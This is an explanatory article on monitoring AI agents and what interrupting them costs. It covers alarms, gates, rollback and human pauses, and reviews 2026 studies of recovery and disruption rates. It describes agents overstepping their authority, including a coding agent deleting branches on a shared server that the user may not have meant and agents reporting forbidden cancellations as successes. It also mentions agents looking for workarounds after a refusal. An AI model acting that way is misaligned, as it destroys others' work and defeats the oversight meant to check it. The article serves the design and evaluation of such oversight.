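# What it costs to interrupt AI agents when a monitor raises an alarm

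## What happens when a monitor interrupts an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions with tools. It runs a command, edits a file or fills in a web form, reads the result, and acts again, sometimes hundreds of times without a person watching. Developers therefore often add a monitor, which is a program or another language model that follows the work and can raise an alarm. Whatever the system then does to the agent's work is called an intervention. The agent may receive a warning and carry on, have one action refused, lose the last hour of its work, or be paused until a person comes to look. Some alarms are wrong, and even a correct one leads to an intervention that delays the agent or discards some of its work.

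### A run with one alarm

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, keeps a log of cases in which its coding agent went further than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a software project, kept separate from the main version until somebody merges it. Programmers have branches on their own machines and usually others on a server the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

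Suppose the same request comes at the end of a slightly longer job, so that there is some work to lose. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file, an example task from Anthropic's developer documentation, and then to clean up old branches.

1. The agent runs the tests. Three fail.
2. It opens the file.
3. It edits the file.
4. It runs the tests again. All pass.
5. It lists the branches on the shared server.
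6. It proposes a command that deletes every branch there whose name fits a pattern.

Each line is a step, which is one action by the agent and the result it gets back. The run is the whole attempt, from the first step to the last. Step 6 has an action but no result yet, because the monitor raises an alarm before the command executes.

Whether that alarm is correct depends on what the user intended. If the user meant local branches, the monitor has saved a colleague's unfinished work. If the team had agreed that morning to clear out the server, the command was fine and the alarm is false. The monitor has to judge from the same four words in both cases.

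### Checking before an action, reviewing after it

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes one of the simplest checks that can run before an agent acts, in this case an airline's customer-service agent. The check, called a "gate", is a small function that takes the tool's name, the details of the request and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". Before the agent cancels a reservation, the gate looks up the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The check has to come first because the cancellation tool accepts any well-formed request. A forbidden cancellation therefore goes through without an error message, and the agent may report success.

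When a monitor checks actions before they run, every action sent to it is delayed until it reaches a verdict, including the harmless ones. The monitor also has to judge each command without seeing its result.

A monitor that reviews steps afterwards doesn't delay the agent. It can see the result and consider many steps together, which matters because a series of individually acceptable steps can add up to something the user would never have approved, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues. But by the time the monitor reviews step 6, the branches are already gone.

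Developers can also start the check and the agent's work at the same time. OpenAI offers this option in its software kit for building agents, but warns that the model may already have run tools or used tokens by the time the check raises an alarm. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and providers usually bill by the token. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises making the agent wait for the check when starting it right away would be too expensive or too risky.

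Some systems check both before and after an action, and respond differently in each case. *Soteria* (2026), which holds agents to formal specifications, discards a proposed call that would break a rule and returns the reason, and the model tries again. If a call has already run and its result breaks a condition, the whole system halts. This happens, for instance, when the cancellation tool returns a reservation without the status "cancelled". Such a result means that the tool description the checks rely on is wrong.

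### Failure alarms and danger alarms

The alarm about the branches is a danger alarm, which concerns an action that may cause harm or go beyond what the user authorised. Other monitors raise failure alarms, which predict that the agent will not finish its task. If the agent had edited the same line five times while the tests kept failing, a failure monitor might well have flagged the run, though nothing in it was dangerous.

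A failure alarm is useful only if it helps the agent finish more tasks. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's results on the same tasks when it works alone and when a monitor intervenes. The recovery rate is the share of would-be failures that intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate is the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures. Suppose the agent alone would fail 40 of 100 tasks. With a recovery rate of 25 percent and a disruption rate of 20 percent, intervention would save ten of those 40 tasks but spoil twelve of the other 60. The agent would finish two fewer tasks than it would alone, even if most of the monitor's alarms were correct.

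Danger alarms do not have to pass that test. Reddy and colleagues point out that stopping unsafe actions can make a monitor worth having even when the agent finishes fewer tasks with it. If the branches hold a month of somebody's work, protecting them is worth leaving a few clean-ups unfinished. Deciding how many unfinished clean-ups to accept requires putting a number on the harm.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between completing a task, completing it using only authorised actions, and safe termination, where the agent abstains or passes the decision to someone else in a way the rules permit. An agent that stops partway through a task to ask what to do has not completed it, but may have done the right thing. A score that counts only completed tasks will therefore underrate a good danger monitor.

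A single action can raise both kinds of alarm. For example, a forbidden cancellation breaks the airline's policy and leaves the wrong entry in the database, so blocking it may be the only way for the agent to get the task right.

### The possible responses

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats doing nothing as a choice. After an error, the system either intervenes or waits, and it decides again as the run goes on. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later and soon had the airline's site open again, so an alarm at the wrong click, though correct, would have been unnecessary.

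A warning changes the run least. In the version that Vasudev and colleagues use, the action goes ahead and the system adds a message saying that failure is likely to the agent's context, the text the model reads before it chooses its next action. The agent keeps all its work, but the message may lead it to abandon a sound plan. A warning of this kind is useless against the deletion, since the branches are gone by the time the agent reads it. Warnings work better on incoming suspicious material. Before the agent sees a web page or file that appears to contain planted instructions, Anthropic attaches a warning to it.

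Block-and-continue means refusing one action, giving the agent the reason, and letting it try another way. Instead of the output of its delete command, the agent gets a message that the user never clearly asked for deletions on the shared server. The tests stay fixed and the list of branches stays in context. The agent can delete the local branches instead, or ask. It loses one step and the approach it had chosen, and if no other approach works, it can't complete the task. Coding products that check each risky action mostly respond this way. After a bare refusal, the agent could still reach the same end with a different command, so OpenAI's *Auto-review* sends it an instruction not to look for a workaround along with the reason for the denial.

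With resampling, the system discards the delete command and has the model propose an action again from the same point. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the second proposal can differ from the first. All earlier work survives, though the model has to generate one action twice. The agent never learns that the command was refused, or why, so it may propose the same one again. *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing rules that a system enforces on agents, includes a more predictable response, in which the rule's author specifies the replacement action in advance. Here that could be a command that only lists the branches the original would delete.

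If the command has already run, the system can try rollback, which restores an earlier state of the environment and lets the agent proceed from there. Vasudev and colleagues undo only the latest action. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent returns to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong, so it doesn't have to repeat the mistake to learn from it. Going back to the end of step 4 would discard the agent's work from steps 5 and 6 but keep the repaired file. It would not bring back the branches, because they were on a server outside the restored environment, and Wang and colleagues point out that restoring local state doesn't reverse effects of that sort. Recovering the branches requires compensation, a new action that makes up for the old one, such as uploading them again from a colleague's machine, if a colleague still has them.

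An agent loses no work when it pauses for a person. In OpenAI's kit, the run records a request for approval instead of executing the action, and the application can store the state of the run and resume it whenever the answer arrives. But the pause takes time, and the agent's environment may change meanwhile, for example if somebody merges one of the branches. It also matters whether work continues until somebody answers. When OpenAI monitors its own systems, it lets the work continue at first. According to The Next Web (2026), alerts page researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

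In a handoff, a stronger model or a person takes over the run. The files stay as they are, but the new model or person has to catch up by reading what happened earlier. If they get a summary instead of the full record, it may omit the reason for the edit in step 3.

A restart begins the task again from the first step. The agent loses all its work, including the tests it fixed. The advantage is that it also loses any misunderstanding in its context. Any branches it deleted stay deleted, so the second attempt starts from a slightly different project.

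Termination ends the run, so the agent can do no more harm or work. In the example, it happens to leave a repaired file behind, but a stop between two edits that depend on each other would leave the project broken.

### Counting alarms

Suppose that agents propose 1,000 actions, ten of them truly harmful, and that the monitor responds as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
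|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, 20 of 990, or about 2 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 8 of 28, or 29 percent. A monitor that flags one harmless action in fifty can still raise mostly false alarms, because harmless actions here outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. Anthropic and many others call the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate, and instead of recall they report the false-negative rate, the share of harmful actions that the monitor misses.

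The share of runs that false alarms interrupt depends on the false-alarm rate per action, the length of the runs, and whether the alarms cluster. Suppose the 1,000 actions come from 50 runs of 20 actions each. The false-alarm rate is 2 percent per action, but if the 20 false alarms fall in 20 different runs, they interrupt 40 percent of all runs. If they all fall in one run, where an agent keeps retrying a command it was allowed to use, the other 49 runs are unaffected.

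For failure monitors, the false-alarm rate is most naturally measured per run, as the share of successful runs that set off an alarm. Many of these monitors score the agent after every step, and each score is another chance to raise a false alarm. *E-valuator* (2025) therefore applies a single statistical test to the growing series of scores, to judge whether they look more like those of successful or unsuccessful runs, and controls the false-alarm rate for that test as a whole.

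### What an interruption takes away

Intervention can make an agent fail at tasks it would otherwise have completed. Other runs still succeed but need more steps and tokens. After the refusal at step 6, for example, the agent might take three more steps to work out which branches exist only on the user's machine. If the run has a fixed step limit, those extra steps can make it fail.

Interruptions also delay the agent's work, and a pause may last minutes or a weekend. Checks take time even when they raise no alarm. In Claude Code, Anthropic explains, a check sends the separate monitoring model part of the run's record along with the pending action, which adds a round trip before the action executes. Checks can also use considerable computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI put its expanded internal monitoring at roughly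 20 percent of the computing it monitors. Monitoring uses this computing even if it never interrupts an agent.

Human attention is the hardest part to measure. Someone asked about step 6 has to recall the request, read the list of branches and perhaps find out who owns them. A false alarm takes as long to look into as a genuine one, and at the precision in the table, that person goes through 28 alarms to find eight genuine ones. Discarding the lowest-scoring alarms would leave fewer to review, but *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) points out that finding a cutoff that keeps the genuine alarms would itself take a good deal of manual checking.

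## When does an interruption make an agent fail a task it would have finished?

The recovery and disruption rates come from running every task with and without the monitor and comparing the results. A single run is not enough to tell whether the monitor made the agent fail, because we can't see how the agent would have done alone.

### The break-even failure rate

Every task falls into one of four groups.

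| | Fails with the monitor | Succeeds with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | A | C (recovered) |
| Succeeds alone | B (disrupted) | D |

The letters stand for numbers of tasks. Out of N tasks, the agent alone fails A + C and finishes B + D. Vasudev and colleagues define the failure rate p as (A + C)/N, the recovery rate r as C/(A + C) and the disruption rate d as B/(B + D). The monitor gains C tasks and loses B. C equals N·p·r and B equals N·(1 − p)·d, so dividing by N gives

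change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive when p·r exceeds d − p·d, or equivalently when the agent's failure rate p exceeds d/(r + d). An agent with a failure rate below that threshold does better without the monitor.

A monitor with a recovery rate of 50 percent and a disruption rate of 5 percent would be very good by the standards of the experiments below. Its break-even failure rate is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time fails slightly more often than that, so the monitor helps a little. In 100 tasks it recovers 5 and spoils 4.5, raising the success rate by half a percentage point. If a better model succeeds 95 percent of the time, a monitor with the same recovery and disruption rates recovers 2.5 tasks and spoils 4.75, lowering the success rate by 2.25 points.

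To break even at the same recovery rate, the monitor would have to lower its disruption rate to 2.6 percent for the agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time, and to 0.5 percent for one that succeeds 99 percent of the time. This assumes that r and d stay the same as the agent improves, and they may not. A strong agent's few remaining failures are probably harder to repair, which would lower r, but false alarms may also disrupt it less often, which would lower d.

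The disruption rate is the share of runs that would have succeeded but are interrupted by the monitor, multiplied by the share of those that then fail. Statistical guarantees tend to cover only the first share. *Learn then Bet* (2026), for example, learns readable rules for when to step in and limits false interventions, but it leaves their effect on the rest of the run to whoever builds the application.

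A monitor can interrupt a large share of successful runs even if it never mistakes good work for an error. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, 71 percent of successful runs recover from at least one error. A monitor that flagged every real error and nothing else would interrupt all of those runs. The disruption rate would stay within 5 percent only if no more than about 7 percent of the interrupted runs failed as a result.

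Agents on desktop and web tasks also fix many of their own errors. Duan and colleagues counted 1,403 errors, of which the agents fixed 725 without help, taking a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. On the tasks where all the models they compared made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64 percent of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 44 percent. If that trend continues, a growing share of the alarms that correctly flag an error will flag one the agent would have fixed anyway.

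### A critic with an AUROC of 0.94

Vasudev and colleagues at the company Writer ran the most discussed test of the formula in February 2026. Their monitor, which they call a critic, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, labelling each step by whether its run eventually succeeded. On tasks it had not seen, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94, where guessing would score 0.5. This means it rated a step from a failed run as riskier than a step from a successful run 94 percent of the time.

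The agents were Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. Each worked on 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from several places; 30 GAIA tasks, which call for web search and other tools; and 202 household chores in ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent controls through text. Results are averages over two or three runs of each benchmark. An agent could take up to 15 actions. The critic could interrupt the agent up to three times, each time when it estimated the chance of failure at above 60 percent.

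The interruption was either a warning to reconsider or a rollback of the latest action. Vasudev and colleagues tested four variants, using each interruption with the critic's raw scores and with calibrated scores, which they had rescaled to correct the critic's overconfidence. The table gives success rates in percent, with the change from the agent alone in brackets.

| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | Best variant | Worst variant |
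|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 (−2.3) | 49.7 (−7.3) |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 (0.0) | 66.7 (−3.6) |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 (−25.5) | 34.7 (−29.3) |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 (−4.4) | 8.9 (−10.0) |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 (−3.3) | 23.3 (−11.1) |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 (−30.0) | 12.2 (−34.5) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 (+2.8) | 6.9 (+1.1) |
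| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 (+1.1) | 13.4 (−1.3) |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 (+0.5) | 15.3 (−0.8) |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no variant beat the agent alone. MiniMax-M2.1 lost 30 points on GAIA even with its best variant. The only notable gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, where the agent alone finished fewer than 6% of tasks, so there were few successes for an interruption to disrupt. That gain is smaller than the 4 points that Vasudev and colleagues say an experiment of this size could reliably detect, and they treat it as evidence only of the effect's direction.

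On HotPotQA, a warning lowered every agent's score slightly more than rollback did, although a warning should be the milder interruption. The effect also depended on the wording. Replacing the stock message with an explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen-3-8B's score from 49.7 to 54.0 percent, still below its score without interruption, but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7 to 24.7 percent.

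*RIPPLE* (2026), a method for teaching coding agents to recover from errors, compares the content of critiques more cleanly. From the same point in a run, a specific and correct critique raised recovery by 23.1 points over no critique, while a generic one of the same length raised it by 2.2. A fluent but misleading critique lowered recovery by 14.2 points and also broke tests that had been passing. Vasudev and colleagues used a generic stock message, so they may have tested close to the least useful kind of advice.

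### Where the losses came from

Vasudev and colleagues tested whether the critic was interrupting too readily by varying the alarm threshold from 40 to 90 percent, using HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B and calibrated rollback. The agent scored between 43 and 54 percent, below the 57 percent it scored without the critic. The 70 percent threshold did best, but its lead means little because the 60 percent threshold scored 51 percent in this test and had averaged 54.7 percent in the main experiment.

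Vasudev and colleagues also interrupted the agent at random. It scored 48.3 percent when they rolled back a random 20 percent of its steps and 41.7 percent when they rolled back half. When the random interruptions were as frequent as the critic's, it scored 49.0 percent, compared with 51.0 percent when the critic chose the moments. They conclude that most of the harm comes from interruption itself and that better prediction would not help much.

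The same numbers could also mean that the critic was much worse at telling good runs from bad ones in live use than its AUROC suggests. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B alone answered 58 correctly. With the critic on, 78 of the 100 runs used up all three interruptions. Since the agent had failed only 42 questions alone, it was interrupted three times on at least 36 of the 58 it had answered correctly.

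AUROC can hide such a weakness because it pools steps from different tasks. A critic that recognises hard questions will score well even if it can't detect whether a particular attempt is going wrong. A small side experiment supports this explanation. Vasudev and colleagues took questions on which two runs of the same agent disagreed and had the critic pick the better run. It was right on 7 of 11 questions for GLM-4.7 and on 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. Training a critic more than twenty times larger on the same data did not raise the AUROC. The study shows that a good offline score does not justify interrupting an agent, but it is weaker evidence that a monitor with few false alarms in live use would do the same damage.

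On HotPotQA, every disruption occurred on a question that the agent had answered correctly at the first or second step when it ran without the monitor. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, the agent had the answer, "gweilo", at once. After three interruptions it gave the term in Chinese characters instead of English, which counted as wrong. In another case the agent knew which star of the series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but an interruption led it to search, the search triggered another interruption, and the run ended without an answer. MiniMax-M2.1 often failed in this way. It gave no answer 3.3 percent of the time without the monitor and 46.1 percent of the time with it.

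Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise waiting until at least the third step to interrupt, which recovered 2 to 3 points. This probably does not carry over to long tasks. The first step on HotPotQA was often the final answer, so interrupting there meant questioning finished work, whereas a hundred-step coding run has no finished work at that point. On ALFWorld, where tasks take many actions, Qwen-3-8B scored 4.3 percent when rollback was delayed until later in the run, compared with 5.8 percent on its own.

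Interruptions also affected the agents differently. Using uncalibrated scores, the critic interrupted GLM-4.7 about 2.5 times per HotPotQA question and MiniMax-M2.1 about 2.8 times. With rollback, GLM-4.7's performance did not change, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell by 26 points. Vasudev and colleagues attribute part of this gap to calibration, which cut GLM-4.7's interruptions by 71 percent and MiniMax-M2.1's by only 3 percent, but the gap was present without calibration.

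### How much disruption is ordinary variation?

An agent can finish a task on one run and fail it on the next, even if nothing else changes. So if an agent finishes a task alone and fails it with a monitor, the monitor may not be the cause. The two-by-two table still counts that task as disrupted, and it counts a task as recovered even if the second attempt succeeded by chance.

Results vary widely between runs of the same model on the same task. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which puts models through aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, 12 models attempted 73 tasks three times each under identical conditions. In 31 percent of the 876 pairings of model and task, the three runs included both successes and failures. A model in *SaaS-Bench* (2026) scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. Overall scores vary less because gains on some tasks offset losses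 on others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that the success rate from a single run of a benchmark varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points through chance alone, and *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) warns that two runs with nearly the same total can have different outcomes on many individual tasks. Recovery and disruption rates count these differences in individual outcomes.

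Vasudev and colleagues did not report how many successes an agent loses on a plain rerun, but we can estimate it from their other figures. They calculated how well each agent would do on HotPotQA if it ran every question twice and only the better run counted. Qwen-3-8B would score 68 percent, 11 points above its usual 57. Those 11 points are questions that failed in the first run and succeeded in the second. If both runs succeed equally often, another 11 points must have gone from success to failure. So about a fifth of the successes (11 of 57) would fail on a rerun with no monitor.

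We can use the same method to estimate the disruption that rollback seems to cause. Vasudev and colleagues give the score each agent would reach with a perfect critic, which interrupts only runs that would fail, so any gain comes entirely from recoveries. For Qwen-3-8B with calibrated rollback, that gain is 7.7 points. The actual result was a loss of 2.3 points, so disruptions must have lowered the score by 10 points, which is 17.5 percent of the runs that would have succeeded without interruption. The table shows this calculation for all three agents.

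| Agent on HotPotQA | Successes lost with rollback | Successes lost on a plain rerun | Failures recovered with rollback | Failures recovered on a plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 18% | 19% | 18% | 26% |
| GLM-4.7 | 9% | 10% | 16% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 46% | 17% | 11% | 31% |

For Qwen-3-8B and GLM-4.7, rollback seems to have lost no more successes than would be expected by chance. For MiniMax-M2.1 it lost far more, and together with the missing answers this leaves little doubt that the interruptions did harm. The results in the last two columns are almost as unfavorable to the monitor, because in all three cases running the task again would have recovered more failures than interrupting it partway through.

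These estimates are rough. In the side experiment with disagreeing runs, eight of roughly 76 questions came out differently for Qwen-3-8B, which would put its loss on a rerun closer to 9 percent than 19. Between half and all of its apparent disruption could then be ordinary variation. The paper's totals also do not always agree. One table pools HotPotQA and GAIA and lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM-4.7, which would be a clear gain, yet no variant produced a gain on either benchmark.

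Vasudev and colleagues used the same random seed for the runs with and without the monitor. But once an interruption changes the text the model reads, the same seed produces different words, and from then on the agent is in effect making a new attempt.

Random variation does not bias the net result, here a loss of 26 points, but it does distort r, d and the threshold calculated from them. If a monitor never does anything, its "recoveries" and "disruptions" are equal in number because both come from chance. Then p·r = (1 − p)·d, which rearranges to d/(r + d) = p. A monitor with no effect therefore appears to have a break-even failure rate equal to the agent's own failure rate, so a calculated threshold close to that rate may only mean that the monitor does very little.

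### The 50-task pilot and a better one

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate p, r and d before switching a monitor on, and using the monitor only if the agent's failure rate, p, is clearly above d/(r + d). In their pilot of Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 89 percent of the time, r was about 12 percent and d was about 56 percent. The failure rate was above the threshold of 82 percent, which met the condition for using the monitor, and the full evaluation then showed a gain.

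An agent that fails 89 percent of its tasks has few successes to disrupt. The published percentages are consistent with three attempts at each of the 50 tasks, of which 16 succeeded and 134 failed without the monitor. With the monitor, nine of the 16 successes became failures and 16 of the 134 failures became successes. That is a net gain of seven attempts in 150, or 4.7 points, which matches the paper's figure for rollback. But nine out of 16 is compatible with a true disruption rate anywhere from about 33 to 77 percent if the successes were independent, and the range may be wider because they came from repeated attempts at the same tasks.

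The overall comparison is no more conclusive. If the monitor had no effect, each of the 25 changed outcomes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split of at least 16 to 9 in the monitor's favour would still occur about 11 percent of the time. On the full set of 202 tasks, rollback gained 1.1 points with calibrated scores and 2.1 without. The pilot also showed a gain, but it was more than twice as large.

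A pilot study would separate the monitor's effect from chance by having the agent attempt every task three times from the same starting conditions, twice without the monitor and once with it. The first run without the monitor sorts the tasks into successes and failures. The second shows how many outcomes change by chance, and the monitored run shows how many change with the monitor on.

Suppose an agent finishes 60 of 100 tasks in a first run without the monitor. When the run is repeated, still without the monitor, the agent fails 11 of those 60 tasks and finishes 11 of the other 40. With the monitor, it fails 14 of the 60 and finishes 12 of the 40. A pilot without the repeat would give a disruption rate of 23 percent and a recovery rate of 30 percent. Subtracting the repeat's results leaves three failures and one recovery due to the monitor, which are 5 percent of the 60 tasks and 2.5 percent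 of the 40. Both calculations give a net loss of two tasks, but only the second shows that the monitor rescues hardly any tasks the agent would otherwise fail. The developer needs to know this before trying the monitor on a different agent.

Random variation between runs would hide real differences of one or three tasks, so each condition needs several repeats. Estimating a disruption rate of around 10 percent to within 5 points takes about 140 successful runs. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten needs about 155 attempts to produce them, and one that succeeds one time in ten needs about 1,400. Strong agents provide little data on the recovery rate because they rarely fail.

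Paired runs can also start at the alarm, where the system saves the agent's state and continues from it both with and without the interruption. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, using Qwen3-14B in ALFWorld. They interrupted the agent with a refresh, in which the system looks at the surroundings again and shows the agent the result. The model always chose its most probable next word, so rerunning a task without a refresh gave exactly the same run. In 93 runs, the agent already had correct information and would have succeeded without a refresh. Adding one made six of those runs fail.

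Even this does not quite isolate the harm, because the refresh adds text that changes what the model writes next, making the rest of the run a new attempt. If every original run succeeded, a new attempt cannot improve the result. When Xiao and colleagues included runs that would have failed, the unneeded refresh rescued two and spoiled six out of 106, and in a second set of 100 tasks it made no net difference. Running several continuations from the alarm with and without the intervention, and some with a harmless filler message in its place, would show how much changing the text alone affects the outcome.

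### Choosing between finished runs

If a fresh attempt recovers more failures than a correction halfway through, a developer can let the agent finish, run the task again and keep the better result, which avoids interrupting a run that was going well. On HotPotQA, always choosing the better of two runs would add 11 points for Qwen-3-8B, 6.7 for GLM-4.7 and 11 for MiniMax-M2.1. Mid-run interventions guided by a perfect critic would add 7.7, 4.7 and 4.0 points, respectively. Vasudev and colleagues recommend selecting between finished runs whenever d is larger than r.

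*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), which studies models that write programs to control robots, also found that a fresh attempt is hard to beat. In its main evaluation, having the model write the program again recovered 68 percent of failures. In an earlier comparison on 252 failures, asking the model to reflect on the failure and repair it recovered 45 percentage points fewer than having it start again. Without that comparison, the repair method would have been credited with recoveries that a second try would have achieved anyway.

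The ceiling for selection assumes that someone always knows which run is better. Where the two runs disagree, a random choice is right half the time and adds nothing, so selection helps only if the chooser does better than chance on those tasks. The critic's results of 7 out of 11 and 2 out of 8 do not show that it can. Selection suits tasks with an independent check, such as a set of tests for code. It at least doubles the computing and, if the runs happen one after the other, the waiting time.

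Comparing two finished runs doesn't solve the problem of danger alarms either. Letting both runs finish is harmless only if each has its own copy of everything it touches. If the task includes cleaning up branches on a shared server, the first run may delete a colleague's work before anyone compares the two runs.

### Newer and stronger agents

Vasudev and colleagues tested agents that are old and limited by the standards of late 2026. All three models were available by February of that year, Qwen-3-8B has only eight billion parameters, and a run ended after 15 actions. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison on frontier models from late 2026. The closest studies use different interventions, and suggest that the losses in the February study were not inevitable.

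*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) contradicts the claim that r and d depend mostly on the agent. It tested several monitors on the same coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the same 50 software tasks. The agent solved 15 tasks alone. The paper's own monitor checks each action before it runs and can send it back with a specific correction. It intervened 242 times, rescued eight tasks and lost one. An earlier system called SWE-PRM, which comments every five steps, intervened 284 times, rescued one task and lost six. With these counts, the formula gives a break-even failure rate of 23 percent for the first monitor and 93 percent for the second.

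Zhao and colleagues also tried their monitor on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which then solved 33 of 50 tasks instead of 30 but used over 50 percent more tokens per task. The three-task gain could easily be chance. In the same paper, a change to how the monitor reuses stored computation altered only a handful of its decisions, yet the weaker agent's score fell from 22 to 18. If the monitor's rates on that weaker agent carried over to an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time, the monitor would lower that agent's success rate by nearly 4 percentage points.

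Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, ran a much larger experiment that didn't need paired runs, because chance differences between runs average out over thousands of calls. In a simulated shop's customer service, they randomly either ran each tool call directly or sent it to a stronger model, which could approve it, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Review raised the success of GPT-5 nano both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read data had close to zero effect overall, although reviewing calls for account details still helped. Both are small models, and Sawarni and colleagues leave open whether the effects shrink as agents get better. A reviewer that approves good calls and supplies a better action for bad ones also disrupts an agent far less than a message predicting failure.

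*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 900,000 runs of four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, on nine benchmarks, with three repeats of every setting. Two of the settings resemble the most and the least that a monitor can tell an agent, although the study did not test alarms. In one, the system returned actual error messages and allowed up to three retries. This never lowered the score by five points or more in 96 comparisons, and it barely increased the typical number of tokens. In the other, the agent had to revise its work once without learning whether anything was wrong, much as it would after a false alarm with no explanation. This doubled the tokens and raised the score by at least five points in only seven of the 96 comparisons.

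## Can an agent carry on after a warning, a blocked action or a second try?

If an intervention leaves the run going, whether the agent finishes its task depends largely on what it reads next and whether it can still take an acceptable action. The generic warnings in the February study mostly lowered task success, but some checks raise it.

### Blocking errors that cannot be repaired

The clearest case of blocked actions raising an agent's success comes from Reddy and colleagues, who built four gates for an airline's customer-service agent. One gate checks whether a reservation may be cancelled, and another checks whether a baggage change follows the fare rules. The other two block any change to the number of passengers and any change to a record that the agent has not read in the current session.

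When a gate rejects an action, the agent loses at least one step, but it gets a short reason and can continue. The gates don't call a language model, so a check that passes adds almost no overhead.

Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the score depends on the final state of the database. GPT-4o mini attempted 50 airline tasks five times each. It succeeded in 29.6 percent of attempts without gates and 42.0 percent with them. A repetition with 15 new attempts per task gave similar rates of 30.8 and 43.1 percent.

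In 78 percent of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. Such a mistake usually makes the agent fail the task, but the agent can still respond to a refusal. On the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something, the success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, which could be chance.

GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, went from 61.2 to 71.6 percent with the same gates. Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once, and the uncertainty range for the gain extends almost to zero.

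The gates also failed in some cases. On one task, GPT-4o mini hit the same rejection repeatedly and failed all five attempts. GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks where gates fired. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections, while the cancellation gate was right in all 161.

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the gain, but their evidence is weak. Removing that gate from a bundle of five lowered success by only 2 points. Removing the passenger gate raised success by 4 points, although it had made just nine rejections, all of them correct. Nine rejections can hardly explain a 4-point change, so differences of this size are probably noise.

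Reddy and colleagues never tested a block without an explanation, so it is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the block and how much from the explanation.

### What to tell the agent after a refusal

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals with and without an explanation. The system checks every tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In one version, the agent learns only that the call did not run. In the other, it also learns which rule it broke and gets a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. Five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 customer-service tasks once with each version and once with no check.

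| | No check | Bare refusal | Refusal with reason and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | – | 5.5% | 9.1% |

The loss from bare refusals is unlikely to be chance, though the 2 points that explanations won back could be. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is better evidence that explanations help. When given a reason, they repeated blocked calls less and more often did what was missing. Even so, they never properly carried out about nine in ten of the refused actions, though some of those should never have happened.

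The largest model scored 71.2 percent when refusals came with explanations and 75.9 percent when they did not. But on 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with bare refusals, the run with explanations contained no refusals, so those differences must have come from ordinary variation between runs.

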